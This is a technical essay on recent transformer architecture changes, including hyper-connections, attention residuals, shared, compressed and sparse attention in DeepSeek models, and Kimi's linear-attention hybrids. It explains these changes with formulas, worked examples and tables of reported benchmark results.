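The residual path in GPT-2 carries one vector per token, and every sublayer reads the whole sum of what came before. Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in a 2024 paper of that name, carry several vectors, or streams, in parallel. DeepSeek-V4 uses a constrained version. If the rows of X are the n streams, the old and new updates are

x ← x + F(x)

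X ← BX + C · F(AX)

Here F is a sublayer, such as attention or an MoE layer. A holds n numbers that combine the streams into a single input for F, C holds n numbers that distribute F's output among the streams, and the n by n matrix B mixes the streams. All three depend partly on the token. F still works on a vector of ordinary width, so the extra arithmetic is small.

The matrix B causes trouble because the network applies one such matrix after another. Suppose there are two streams and every B has the rows (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1). If the streams start equal, each matrix makes them 10% larger, and after 100 matrices they are almost 14,000 times as large. DeepSeek found that training with unconstrained hyper-connections was often unstable in models with many layers.

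The constrained form, mHC (for "manifold-constrained hyper-connections"), requires B to be doubly stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and every row and column sums to one. For example, if B has the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), streams holding 3 and 1 become 2.8 and 1.2, which still total 4. Such a matrix never increases the overall length of the signal. The product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so this guarantee holds at any depth, including for gradients in the backward pass. To construct B, the network exponentiates a matrix of raw values to make them positive, then alternately rescales the columns and the rows to sum to one, for 20 rounds.

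The same property can also make the streams nearly identical after repeated mixing. In the example, the difference between the two streams falls from 2 to 1.6 in one step and to about 0.2 after ten. In *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained versions of an MoE model with 15 billion weights to test which parts of the design are useful.

| Residual path | Loss | Average of five benchmarks |
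|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sum | 1.678 | 52.4 |
| Four streams, learned A and C, no mixing | 1.660 | 55.4 |
| Same, with unconstrained mixing | 1.657 | 56.2 |
| Same, with doubly stochastic mixing (mHC) | 1.659 | 55.0 |
| Doubly stochastic mixing, fixed A and C | 1.678 | 52.5 |

Nearly all of mHC's benefit thus came from learning what to read from the streams and where to write. The doubly stochastic matrix made mixing safe but removed most of its value. However, in a stress test at ten times the normal learning rate, mHC produced enormous gradient spikes, while the version without mixing remained stable. Zhang and colleagues were promoting their own simpler design, and the differences between the multi-stream versions are small. But multiple streams also outperformed an ordinary residual path at 30 billion weights, where mHC raised the average score on 14 benchmarks from 59.3 to 62.9.

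In these experiments, mHC added less than 1% to the arithmetic but between 7 and 27% to training time, with the smallest increase in the widest models. Most of the extra time comes from moving four streams to and from memory at every sublayer. In operation, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash combines the streams using the A from the previous block, so the processor doesn't have to wait for the current block's A. This halved the memory traffic with a negligible loss of quality.

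### Attention residuals

Kimi K3 keeps vectors of ordinary width but replaces the running sum with attention over depth. *Attention Residuals* (2026), a paper by the team that built the model, starts from the observation that a residual path resembles a recurrent network, since each layer receives one vector into which all the earlier outputs have been added. The new design lets each sublayer take a weighted average of those outputs instead:

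input to sublayer l = Σ αᵢ · vᵢ, with α = softmax(w · RMSNorm(vᵢ))

The vectors vᵢ are the token's embedding and the outputs of earlier sublayers for the same token. Each sublayer has a single learned query w, which it uses for every token. The weights α still vary from token to token because the vectors vᵢ do. All queries are initialized to zero, so at the start of training each sublayer's input is a plain average of these vectors.

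Keeping every earlier output takes a lot of resources when a model's layers are spread over many processors. The practical version groups layers into blocks, sums the outputs within each block as before, and applies attention only to the block totals, the embedding and the unfinished sum of the current block. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that K3 divides its 93 layers into eight blocks, so a sublayer attends to at most nine vectors. The reported overhead is about 4% in training and 2% in running the model.

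In models with 528 million active weights, two quite different designs lowered the loss by almost the same amount, from 1.719 with ordinary residuals to 1.693 with block attention residuals and 1.694 with a light version of mHC. In a smaller model, learned weights that were the same for every token achieved only part of the gain, which fits the evidence from hyper-connections that a layer benefits from selecting its input.

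The team then trained a model of 48 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens, with and without the change. Attention residuals matched or improved the score on all 15 benchmarks. MMLU rose from 73.5 to 74.6, and GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 36.9 to 44.4. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the larger gain is about 15 more correct answers and could be partly luck. The layers' outputs also stopped growing steadily in size with depth, which was the weakness of the pre-norm order.

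Raschka calls attention residuals the one component change in Kimi K3 that is not an efficiency tweak. By the replacement test, they have a stronger claim to being fundamental than any other change outside attention, because they discard the running sum that every transformer had used, while mHC keeps more of it. But the change is smaller in practice than in the formula, because the block version still sums outputs within each block and the trained layers put most of their weight on the layer just before.

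The residual changes do less well on the other tests. Across training budgets, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.057 for ordinary residuals and 0.058 for the block version, so the block version's advantage, equivalent to about 1.25 times the computation, hardly grew with scale. The published experiments don't show that either design made a new model size or context length possible. Going back to the plain sum would raise the loss by roughly 1%. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes attention residuals as making the model more expressive, which is true only in a loose sense. Both designs combine a fixed number of vectors belonging to one token, however long the text is, so a constant-depth circuit can still compute the result and the TC0 limit remains.

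## Cheaper attention through shared, compressed and sparse memory

Attention is the only part of the block that needs more computation per token as the text gets longer, so its total computation grows with the square of the length. The KV cache grows in proportion to the length. Most changes to attention since 2019 reduce the computation, the size of the cache, or both.

### The two costs at a million tokens

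Take a model with 80 layers, each with 64 heads of width 128, that stores every number in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. Each token adds a key and a value for every head in every layer, so the KV cache grows per token by

80 × 64 × 128 × 2 × 2 bytes = 2.6 megabytes

The cache for a single conversation of one million tokens needs 2.6 terabytes. Holding it would take 33 A100 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, not counting the model's weights. If the 64 heads shared 8 sets of keys and values, the cache would take 0.33 megabytes per token, or 0.33 terabytes in total, which five of these processors could hold.

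The computation per token also grows with the length of the context. Comparing a query with one key and adding in the matching value takes about 512 FLOP per head, or 2.6 million across all heads and layers. With feed-forward networks of the 2017 proportions, this model would have about 64 billion weights, and the rest of its work on a token would take about 130 billion FLOP. Attention takes more computation than the rest beyond about 49,000 tokens, and 20 times as much at the millionth token.

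During generation, the processor also has to read the whole cache for every new token. Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, calculated how much memory traffic this causes for each arithmetic operation. For n tokens, a network of width D and b texts processed together, the ratio is on the order of

n/D + 1/b

The second term comes from the weights, which the processor can read once for all b texts. The first comes from the KV cache, which differs for each text, so larger batches don't reduce it. Processors can calculate up to a hundred times faster than they can fetch numbers from memory, so as n approaches D they spend most of their time waiting for data.

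### Sharing keys and values between heads

Shazeer's solution was multi-query attention, in which every head keeps its own query but all heads use the same keys and values:

multi-head: headᵢ = softmax(qᵢKᵢᵀ / √d) Vᵢ

multi-query: headᵢ = softmax(qᵢKᵀ / √d) V

Sharing one set of keys and values across all heads divides the size of the cache by the number of heads. Shazeer tested this on a translation model with eight heads, widening the feed-forward layers to keep the number of weights the same. The time to generate a token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, while BLEU fell only from 26.7 to 26.5. A model with a single ordinary head scored 25.8, so separate queries keep most of the benefit of multiple heads. The loss rose by about 1%, which in a language model could take as much as 22% more training computation to recover.

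Multi-query attention was harder to train. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) trained several T5 models with it from scratch. The loss spiked frequently during pretraining, and the models diverged as soon as they were fine-tuned on long inputs. Their alternative, grouped-query attention, divides the heads into groups and gives each group one set of keys and values. It is equivalent to multi-query attention when there is only one group, and to ordinary attention when there are as many groups as heads. The table shows their results for the largest T5 model, averaged over seven tasks in summarization, translation and question answering.

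| Attention | Sets of keys and values | Average score | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 64 | 47.2 | 1.51 |
| Grouped-query | 8 | 47.1 | 0.28 |
| Multi-query | 1 | 46.6 | 0.24 |

The team built the two models with shared keys and values from the finished multi-head model instead of training them from scratch. They averaged the key matrices and the value matrices separately within each group of heads, then continued pretraining for 5% of the original number of steps. The grouped version worked reasonably well even before this extra training. Heads in the same group lose some of their independence, but the scores suggest that most of that independence was unnecessary, although the team warns that its measure of summary quality is flawed.

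### Latent attention

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model in 2024, stores a short vector from which each head can compute its own keys and values. If x is a token's vector, the layer computes

c = xD, kᵢ = cUᵢ, vᵢ = cWᵢ

and caches only c. Here D is a learned matrix that compresses x, and each head has its own matrices Uᵢ and Wᵢ. Rebuilding a million keys for every new token would be very slow, but the model can avoid it by moving Uᵢ to the other side of the dot product:

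qᵢ · kᵢ = (qᵢUᵢᵀ) · c

The layer transforms the query once and compares it directly with the cached vectors. It can also average the vectors c first and then apply Wᵢ to the result. RoPE interferes with the direct comparison because its rotation depends on the positions and comes between the query and key matrices. DeepSeek therefore gives each token a small extra key, shared by all heads, that carries the rotation.

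The table applies these methods to the example model, with 512 numbers in c and without the small extra key.

| Method | Cache per token | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 2.6 megabytes | 2.6 terabytes |
| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 328 kilobytes | 328 gigabytes |
| Latent, 512 numbers | 82 kilobytes | 82 gigabytes |
| Multi-query | 41 kilobytes | 41 gigabytes |

Latent attention takes twice the memory of multi-query attention but lets every head have different keys. The keys are less independent than in ordinary attention, because all 64 heads derive their keys and values from the same 512 numbers. Generation also takes more arithmetic, since each comparison involves vectors of 512 numbers instead of 128. The extra arithmetic is usually worthwhile when the processor would otherwise be idle while data loads from memory.

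### Windows and learned selection

All these methods still compare each token with every earlier one. A layer with a sliding window of 128 tokens compares each token with at most 128, and its cache stops growing once the window is full, but it cannot directly access older tokens. In Shazeer's experiments, limiting the decoder to the latest 32 tokens lowered BLEU by only 0.1. However, the decoder could still attend to the whole source text, so this result is weak evidence about long documents.

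In principle, each layer in a stack of windowed layers can pass information up to 127 tokens further, but in practice the reach seems much shorter. When a user resumes a conversation, DeepSeek's latest model may have to rebuild the window caches of its 20 lower layers. Rebuilding them exactly would require replaying 20 × 128 tokens, but DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* that replaying only the last 128 barely affected answer quality. That model has another route to older text, so its windowed layers may have learned to handle only local information.

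DeepSeek-V3.2, a model of 2025, lets each token search the whole text but read only a small part of it. A small network called an indexer first gives every earlier token s a score for the current token t:

I(t, s) = Σ wₕ · max(0, qₕ · kₛ), over the indexer's heads h

The queries q and keys k are separate from those of the main attention, and the weights w depend on the current token. For example, if two heads have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and their dot products are 2 and −1, the score is 1.4, because the negative dot product counts as zero. The layer keeps the tokens with the highest scores and applies ordinary attention only to those.

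Selection reduces computation but doesn't shrink the cache, because a later token may need any of the entries that the current one skipped. The indexer's own keys make the cache larger. The indexer scans the entire text, so computation still grows with the square of the length, though each comparison takes much less work. If the indexer misses a relevant token, that token gets no weight, whereas ordinary attention gives every token at least a little.

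*Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* (Fu, Wang and Li, 2026) avoids the scan by sending each token to a few heads, as a mixture-of-experts router sends it to a few experts. Each head stores and searches only the tokens it received. If each token uses 8 of 32 heads and the load is even, the cache is a quarter the size of one for 32 ordinary heads, and a new token reads a sixteenth as many entries. But two tokens with no head in common can't interact directly in that layer.

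### Compressed attention in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek-V4 stores fewer entries than there are tokens. For each token j, a layer computes a candidate entry Cⱼ of 512 numbers and a vector of scores Zⱼ of the same length. It then merges a block of tokens into one entry:

C = Σ Sⱼ ⊙ Cⱼ, with S = softmax(Z + B)

B is a learned adjustment for each position in the block. The softmax runs across the tokens separately for each of the 512 numbers, so the first number can come mostly from one token and the second mostly from another.

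Roughly half the layers use compressed sparse attention, which stores one entry for every four tokens. Each entry draws on eight tokens, so it overlaps with the one before it. At a million tokens, such a layer holds 250,000 entries. In the larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an indexer like that of V3.2 selects 1,024 of them. The other layers use heavily compressed attention, which merges 128 tokens into one entry. This leaves about 7,800 entries at a million tokens, few enough for the layer to attend to all of them.

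A token can't use the entry for its own block, because that entry also contains information about later tokens. Every layer therefore also keeps the latest 128 tokens uncompressed in a sliding window.

Each entry serves as both key and value for all the heads, so rotating the keys with RoPE also rotates the values. The output would therefore carry the absolute positions of the tokens it came from. To prevent this, the layer rotates the output back by the current token's position, which leaves only the distances between the current token and those tokens.

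*DeepSeek-V4* reports that at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's FLOP per token and 10% of its KV cache, despite having more active weights. The cache is about 2% of what a common form of grouped-query attention (8 groups, heads of width 128) would need. The model's settings imply a cache of about 5 kilobytes per token, or 5 gigabytes for a million tokens. Part of the saving comes from storing most of the numbers in 8 bits, which nearly halves the cache.

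Compression can lose exact wording, since a single entry stands for several tokens. On MRCR, a test of finding specific passages in long conversations, V4's accuracy was stable up to 128,000 tokens and then declined visibly. At a million tokens, V4-Pro scored 83.5, against 76.3 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. We can't tell how much of the decline comes from compression, because DeepSeek did not publish a version of V4 with full attention for comparison.

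### The encoder returns in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, cuts the cache further by sharing it between layers. Only four of its 40 layers write cache entries for the whole text. The first two layers use only sliding windows, and the other 34 read the entries an earlier layer has stored. Of these 34 layers, 30 reuse an earlier layer's selection of 512 entries, while four make a new selection from the shared entries. Every layer still has its own queries and sliding window.

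*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives the cache size as 890 bytes per token, which matches the settings it lists exactly. Each entry has 512 4-bit numbers plus scaling factors, which take 288 bytes together, and an indexer key of 68 bytes, for a total of 356. Four layers write to the cache. Three of them store one entry for every two tokens and the fourth stores one for every token, so the cache grows by an average of 2.5 entries per token, or 2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes.

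A million tokens therefore take 0.89 gigabytes, plus a few megabytes for the windows. DeepSeek's first model needed 437 times as much per token, or about 0.39 megabytes. Storing each number in roughly 4 bits instead of 16 accounts for a factor of about 3.6. The remaining factor of about 120 comes from storing fewer numbers, which is a change to the architecture.

Increasing the context from 4,000 tokens to a million also raises computation per token by only a quarter, with low-precision operations given less weight in the count. One reason is that the first indexer in the upper half of the network scans the whole text and selects at most 16,384 candidates, and the four later indexers there search only those.

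The network's two halves form what DeepSeek calls a causal encoder-decoder. In an ordinary decoder, the keys in layer 30 depend on the output of layer 29, so the model must run every prompt token through all the layers to fill the cache. In V4.1-Flash, the long-range keys and values of the upper 20 layers come from the output of layer 20, so most prompt tokens can stop there. This nearly halves the computation for reading a prompt. It matters most for agents, models that work through long tasks with tools, because they read far more text than they write.

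| | Transformer of 2017 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the encoder | source text | prompt and output |
| Tokens in the decoder | output | output and the last 128 tokens of the prompt |
| Direction of attention in the encoder | both ways | backward only |
| Source of the decoder's long-range keys and values | encoder's final output | encoder's final output |
| Decoder's attention to encoder and to recent tokens | two separate steps | one combined step |

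As in the 2017 transformer, the decoder in V4.1-Flash reads a memory built from the encoder's final output. But the 2017 encoder was a separate network for a separate text, whereas the new one is the lower half of a single stack that every token passes through. Its attention also runs only backward, which lets the model keep its cache as new tokens arrive. In a two-way encoder, each new token would change the vectors of all earlier ones, and the model would have to rebuild the cache. So V4.1-Flash is closer to a decoder-only model whose upper half no longer makes its own long-range memory, and it doesn't reverse the move to decoder-only models that led to GPT-2.

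The smaller cache had no obvious effect on quality. Before post-training, V4.1-Flash scored 45.2 on LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long texts, while V4-Flash, whose cache is four times as large, scored 44.7 and V4-Pro scored 51.5. But V4.1-Flash has about twice as many weights as V4-Flash and better training data, which may hide some loss from the smaller cache. DeepSeek acknowledges that wrong selections and approximate rebuilding of the windows could still cause failures in situations it hasn't tested.

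### Whether these are only efficiency changes

Full attention can give weight to any earlier token, and every method here restricts that in some way to save memory or arithmetic. Grouped-query attention is a good example of a method that only improves efficiency. It came within 0.1 points of the original and ran five times as fast. If every method were like this, the best any could do would be to match the original, and a developer with unlimited hardware would have no reason to use them.

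Agents working over a million tokens depend on these savings. With ordinary attention, the example model would need 33 processors just to store the cache for one such conversation. At 890 bytes per token, one processor could hold the caches for about 90. The savings also affect training, because reinforcement learning on long tasks requires the model to generate many long attempts. DeepSeek found that extending the context to a million tokens during this training kept improving results on very long tasks, such as those in Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. DeepSeek credits essentially all its post-training gains to better tasks and training environments, but a model with a 2.6-terabyte cache could hardly have been trained on the longest of those tasks.

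Some evidence suggests that restricting attention can also improve quality. Fu and colleagues report that their design can outperform models that have the same total number of weights but use every head for every token. They also cite Native Sparse Attention, a 2025 design that scored higher on average than its full-attention baseline. This may be because the many irrelevant tokens in a long text together draw attention away from the relevant ones. Fu and colleagues trained models of only 0.6 to 1.2 billion weights, so it is unclear whether the advantage would hold at the size of V4-Pro.

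The reply seems stronger when applied to the methods as a group. Million-token agents need some way to reduce memory use, but probably not any particular one. With grouped-query attention alone, each million-token conversation would need five processors, which is expensive but feasible. Kimi K3 reaches that length by replacing most of its attention layers with recurrent ones.

### How they do on the five tests

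These changes to attention most clearly pass the feasibility test. Apart from mixture-of-experts layers, probably no other change since 2017 has done as much to extend what developers can afford to run.

The removal test gives a split result because developers can swap these methods for one another much more easily than they can do without all of them. Developers have replaced individual methods quickly. V4.1-Flash dropped heavily compressed attention, which V4 had used in half its layers, and Ainslie and colleagues changed a finished model's attention using 5% of its pretraining compute. But returning to a full cache for every head would require a prohibitive amount of memory for million-token contexts.

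None of the methods extends what a transformer can compute in principle. Selecting the 512 highest scores only requires counting, because an entry qualifies if fewer than 512 others score higher. Constant-depth circuits with threshold gates can count, so the designs stay within TC0. A single layer can lose abilities, however. Ordinary attention can average over a whole text in one step, for example to find what share of its tokens are commas, but a layer that reads 512 entries out of a million can only estimate this.

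The published savings grow with the length of the text, not with the amount of training computation, so they provide little evidence on the scaling test. Ainslie and colleagues point out that for a text of fixed length, the cache grows in proportion to a network's width, while the weights grow with its square. The cache is therefore a relatively smaller burden in a larger model, and the advantage of shrinking it declines as models grow.

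The result of the replacement test depends on how much of attention a design changes. Grouped-query and latent attention only change how the model stores keys and values, and each token still takes a weighted average over all earlier ones. With learned selection, the model first searches for the earlier tokens to use and then attends only to those. V4.1-Flash also drops the rule that each layer builds its own memory of the text, which every transformer from 2017 to GPT-2 followed. This is a substantial redesign, more than a refinement of one part. However, the layers still match queries against stored keys and average the values with a softmax, and the store still grows with every token.

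## Models that replace most attention with recurrent layers

Recurrent layers keep a memory of fixed size, as the LSTM did, instead of one that grows with the text. In some large models of 2026, they outnumber attention layers by about three to one. These hybrid models are the strongest evidence against the view that developers have made only minor improvements to the transformer.

### From softmax attention to a matrix memory

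For a single token with query q, ordinary attention computes

y = Σ exp(q · kₛ / √d) vₛ / Σ exp(q · kₛ / √d)

where both sums run over the current token and all earlier ones. Because the exponential combines each key with the current query, the layer has to keep every key for later queries. Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, show how linear attention avoids this. It replaces the exponential with a product of two separate parts, φ(q) · φ(kₛ), where φ is a function that turns one vector into another. The upper sum then becomes

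Σ (φ(q) · φ(kₛ)) vₛ = (Σ vₛ φ(kₛ)ᵀ) φ(q)

The bracket on the right doesn't contain the query. It is a matrix M, and the layer can update it one token at a time:

M ← M + v φ(k)ᵀ

y = M φ(q)

This is a recurrent network whose memory is a matrix. Unlike in the LSTM, nothing in the update depends on the layer's previous output, so training can still run in parallel. The lower sum also becomes a running total, but recent versions usually leave it out and normalize the output instead.

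M stays the same size however long the text is. SemiAnalysis estimates that the version in Kimi K3 takes roughly 7D² FLOP per head of width D to generate a token, or about 115,000 FLOP at a width of 128. Ordinary attention takes about 512 FLOP per head for each earlier token, so it needs less computation for about the first 220 tokens, but about 4,500 times as much at the millionth.

Linear attention approximates the original formula. A finite φ can reproduce the first few terms of the exponential's Taylor series, but even stopping at the squared term turns each 64-number key into 4,161 numbers. Most recent designs use a simple φ instead of approximating the exponential, and the formulas below omit it.

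### Decay and overwriting

Plain linear attention only adds to its memory, so old information stays and interferes with new. State-space models, which come from control theory, let old information fade. The best-known is Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in 2023. Mamba-2 multiplies each head's memory by a number α between 0 and 1, computed from the current token, before adding the new value. If α stays at 0.99, a stored value loses half its strength in 69 tokens.

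Decay weakens everything in a head's memory, including what the model still needs. The delta rule, used in a layer called DeltaNet, makes a more precise correction. It first reads what the memory holds for the current key, then writes only the difference between that and the new value:

M ← M + β(v − Mk)kᵀ

The number β sets the strength of the correction. If k has length 1 and β is 1, reading with k afterwards gives exactly v. Gated DeltaNet multiplies M by a decay factor α before this correction. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from the company behind Kimi K3, does the same but uses a separate decay factor for each column of M.

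Suppose a memory holds the value (3, 1) under the key (1, 0) and the value (2, 5) under the key (0, 1), so M = [3, 2; 1, 5]. A new token then arrives with the key (1, 0) and the value (0, 4), perhaps because a character in a story has moved to another city. The table shows what each layer reads afterwards, with β = 1 and α = 0.5. For KDA, the decay rates are 0.5 for the first column and 1 for the second.

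| Layer | Update | Read with (1, 0) | Read with (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | M + vkᵀ | (3, 5) | (2, 5) |
| Mamba-2 | αM + vkᵀ | (1.5, 4.5) | (1, 2.5) |
| DeltaNet | M + β(v − Mk)kᵀ | (0, 4) | (2, 5) |
| Gated DeltaNet | decay M by α, then apply the delta rule | (0, 4) | (1, 2.5) |
| KDA | decay each column separately, then apply the delta rule | (0, 4) | (2, 5) |

When a new value is meant to replace an old one stored under the same key, linear attention returns the sum of the two. DeltaNet can replace the old value exactly and leave an unrelated value alone, but it can't clear out old information until a new value arrives under a similar key. Gated DeltaNet can clear it sooner, but doing so also weakens unrelated values. KDA can let one part of the memory fade while keeping another.

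### What a fixed memory loses

The example works because its two keys are perpendicular. In two dimensions, any third key must overlap with at least one of them. If DeltaNet next stores (1, 1) under the key (0.6, 0.8), reading with (1, 0) gives (−0.36, 0.76) instead of (0, 4). A head with keys of 128 numbers can use at most 128 perpendicular keys. Its memory holds 16,384 numbers, as many as an ordinary attention head of that width stores for 64 tokens.

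No update rule can fully solve this problem. A memory of b bits has only 2ᵇ possible states, so if there are more than 2ᵇ possible texts, at least two of them must leave it in the same state. A purely recurrent model therefore can't copy every text beyond some length, whereas attention can return to the original tokens. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) name retrieval from long texts as the main weakness of purely linear models, so they kept full attention in every fourth layer.

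Siems, Grazzi and colleagues show the effect clearly in *Complex KDA* (2026). They trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, one with KDA alone and one with attention in every fourth layer.

| Test | KDA only | KDA with attention |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense and general knowledge, average of nine tests | 54.1 | 53.9 |
| SQuAD, answering questions about a passage | 38.2 | 42.7 |
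| SWDE, extracting facts from web pages | 49.6 | 64.8 |
| FDA, extracting facts from regulatory documents | 30.4 | 64.8 |

The attention layers made no real difference to the score in the first row but more than doubled the score in the last. A developer who looked only at common-sense tests could wrongly conclude that attention is unnecessary.

### What recurrence can add

Mamba's type of recurrence doesn't help much with tracking something that changes step by step, such as which cup hides a ball as the cups are shuffled, though other recurrent layers might. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proved that Mamba and similar models, with a fixed number of layers, stay within TC0, the same limit that applies to transformers. When the memory only decays, each stored value is multiplied by all the later values of α. A constant-depth circuit can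 compute these products and add up the results without going through the text step by step. Multiplying numbers also gives the same answer in any order, whereas the order of the shuffles affects where the ball ends up.

The delta rule can do more because it multiplies the memory M by a matrix, I − βkkᵀ, and the order of matrix multiplications matters. Suppose the two columns of M hold the contents of two cups, and k = (1, −1)/√2. With β = 2, the matrix is [0, 1; 1, 0], which swaps the columns. With β = 1, it is [0.5, 0.5; 0.5, 0.5], which replaces both columns with their average, so the original contents can't be recovered. Standard versions of DeltaNet and KDA keep β below 1, which is why Olmo Hybrid doubles it.

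Siems and colleagues extend KDA by also allowing negative decay rates. A rate of −1 flips the sign of one coordinate, and combining this flip with a reflection gives a rotation. For instance, a layer that rotates its memory by a fifth of a turn per token can count tokens modulo 5. They prove that one such layer can track any rearrangement of four objects, and that three layers are enough for any fixed number of objects, while the known constructions for Gated DeltaNet use four layers.

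They also trained single-layer models on sequences of up to 32 rearrangements and tested them on longer ones. Standard KDA failed to generalize for three and four objects. The extended version did well, though its accuracy for four objects still declined at long lengths. In theory, the layer can also handle a harder task with five objects, but ordinary training did not find a solution.

The extension made almost no difference to the language models. At 1.3 billion weights, the average on the common-sense tests was 54.1 with or without it. The extension slowed the layer by only 3 to 4%, so it may still be worth having for a model that must simulate programs, but the ordinary benchmarks provide no evidence for that.

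### Whether attention has to take quadratic time

Recurrent layers avoid attention's quadratic running time by computing something else. A better algorithm might instead compute ordinary attention faster, though several proofs seemed to rule that out. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2023) proved that attention takes quadratic time, even to approximate, unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is false. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently published algorithms that disprove SETH.

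SETH is a conjecture about satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of clauses. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps, and under SETH no algorithm can do substantially better for clauses of every fixed size. SETH is connected to attention through the orthogonal vectors problem, which is to determine, given two lists of N vectors with entries of 0 or 1, whether any vector in one list is perpendicular to any vector in the other.

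The reduction from satisfiability to orthogonal vectors splits the n variables into two halves, each with N = 2^(n/2) possible settings. Each setting becomes a vector with a 1 for every clause it fails to satisfy. A setting from each half together satisfy every clause exactly when their vectors have no 1 in the same place, which makes the vectors orthogonal. An algorithm that found an orthogonal pair in N^(2−δ) steps, for some fixed δ above zero, would therefore solve satisfiability in about 2^((1−δ/2)n) steps. Attention can encode this search by using one list of vectors as queries and the other as keys, scaled so that an orthogonal pair shows up in the output.

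Refuting the satisfiability hypothesis leaves open the conjecture that no algorithm for orthogonal vectors is much faster than quadratic. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, points out that the reduction goes only one way, so a fast algorithm for satisfiability doesn't give one for orthogonal vectors. The best known algorithm for orthogonal vectors still approaches quadratic time as the vectors get longer.

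The theorem by Duman Keles and colleagues is therefore unsupported in the form that relies on SETH. So is the original form of a sharper result by Alman and Song, which finds that heads whose width grows with the logarithm of the text's length need quadratic time once the entries are large enough. But according to *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026), both bounds also follow directly from the orthogonal vectors conjecture, a weaker assumption, so they still hold if that conjecture is true.

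The assumption is less secure than it was, because SETH had been one of the main reasons to believe it. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) derives the hardness of orthogonal vectors from a new assumption, but for longer vectors than those in Alman and Song's theorem. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* by Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) defends a different replacement, that satisfiability can't be solved in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps. This is too weak to help here, because a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would only reduce the time for satisfiability to 2^((1−δ/2)n) steps, which the replacement allows. Chukhin proves a near-quadratic bound without unproved assumptions, but only for constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT, which are much weaker than a real computer.

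None of this has yet made attention faster in practice. Huang and Chen give an algorithm that beats quadratic time for any fixed head width and runs in nearly linear time when the width is two or three. But by their formula, the exponent is already about 1.94 at a width of 64, before counting overhead that grows with the width. The proofs also apply only to computing softmax attention accurately, and they don't show that a language model needs to do that.

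### Matched comparisons

The best evidence on that point is the Kimi Linear experiment. Zhang and colleagues trained three models on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe, each with 48 billion weights, 3 billion of them active. One used latent attention in every layer, and the other two were hybrids that replaced most of those attention layers with recurrent ones.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | RULER, 128,000 tokens |
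|---|---|---|
| Latent attention only | 47.2 | 81.3 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet | 47.9 | 80.5 |
| Hybrid with KDA | 51.0 | 84.3 |

The KDA hybrid beat full attention on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and on RULER, a test of long-context ability. It also used up to 75% less KV cache and generated text up to six times as fast at a million tokens. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid roughly tied with full attention, so the quality improvement seems to come from the particular recurrent layer. The memory saving comes from having fewer attention layers.

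The team also varied the ratio of KDA to attention layers in smaller models. Validation perplexity was 5.77 with attention alone, 5.66 at one to one, 5.65 at three to one, 5.70 at seven to one and 5.82 at fifteen to one. The best ratio, three to one, lowered the loss by about 1.2% compared with attention alone.

Kimi's researchers were testing their own invention, but others have found that KDA has similar advantages over Gated DeltaNet. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that switching to KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 in models of 5 to 15 billion weights. Cerruti and colleagues also got their lowest loss with KDA, though their models had only 350 million weights.

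### Who has adopted hybrids

MiniMax, another Chinese company, by contrast used linear attention in seven of every eight layers of its 2025 model M1, then returned to full attention throughout in M2, released later that year. Its engineers explained that their hybrids had matched full attention on standard benchmarks but did worse on multi-step reasoning at larger scale. They also found the software for linear attention immature. SemiAnalysis lists the later M3 as using sparse attention, which is another way to reduce computation.

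Differences in design help explain why the two companies got different results. MiniMax used an older form of linear attention without the delta rule, and its seven-to-one ratio was higher than the one that worked best in Kimi's experiments. Mamba-2, which also lacks the delta rule, failed Kimi's tests of copying, recall and tracking. MiniMax's experience is therefore good evidence against its own design but weaker evidence against hybrids in general. It also shows that benchmarks can fail to reveal a loss in ability.

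Several other developers have chosen hybrids. Olmo Hybrid and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next both use Gated DeltaNet, and SemiAnalysis also lists Qwen3.5 as a hybrid. GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, combines KDA with attention. DeepSeek has instead kept to compressed and sparse attention.

Kimi K3 is the largest example, with KDA in 69 of its 93 layers and latent attention in the other 24. Raschka describes it as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear. K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, keeps all 69 recurrent layers and reduces attention further in the other 24. Each of those layers now uses an indexer to select at most 2,048 tokens instead of attending to the whole text.

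It is unclear how much of K3's quality comes from recurrence. Kimi reports that K3 turns computation into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor K2, but this figure combines the effects of changes to architecture, training and data. There is no published version of K3 with attention in every layer to compare it with.

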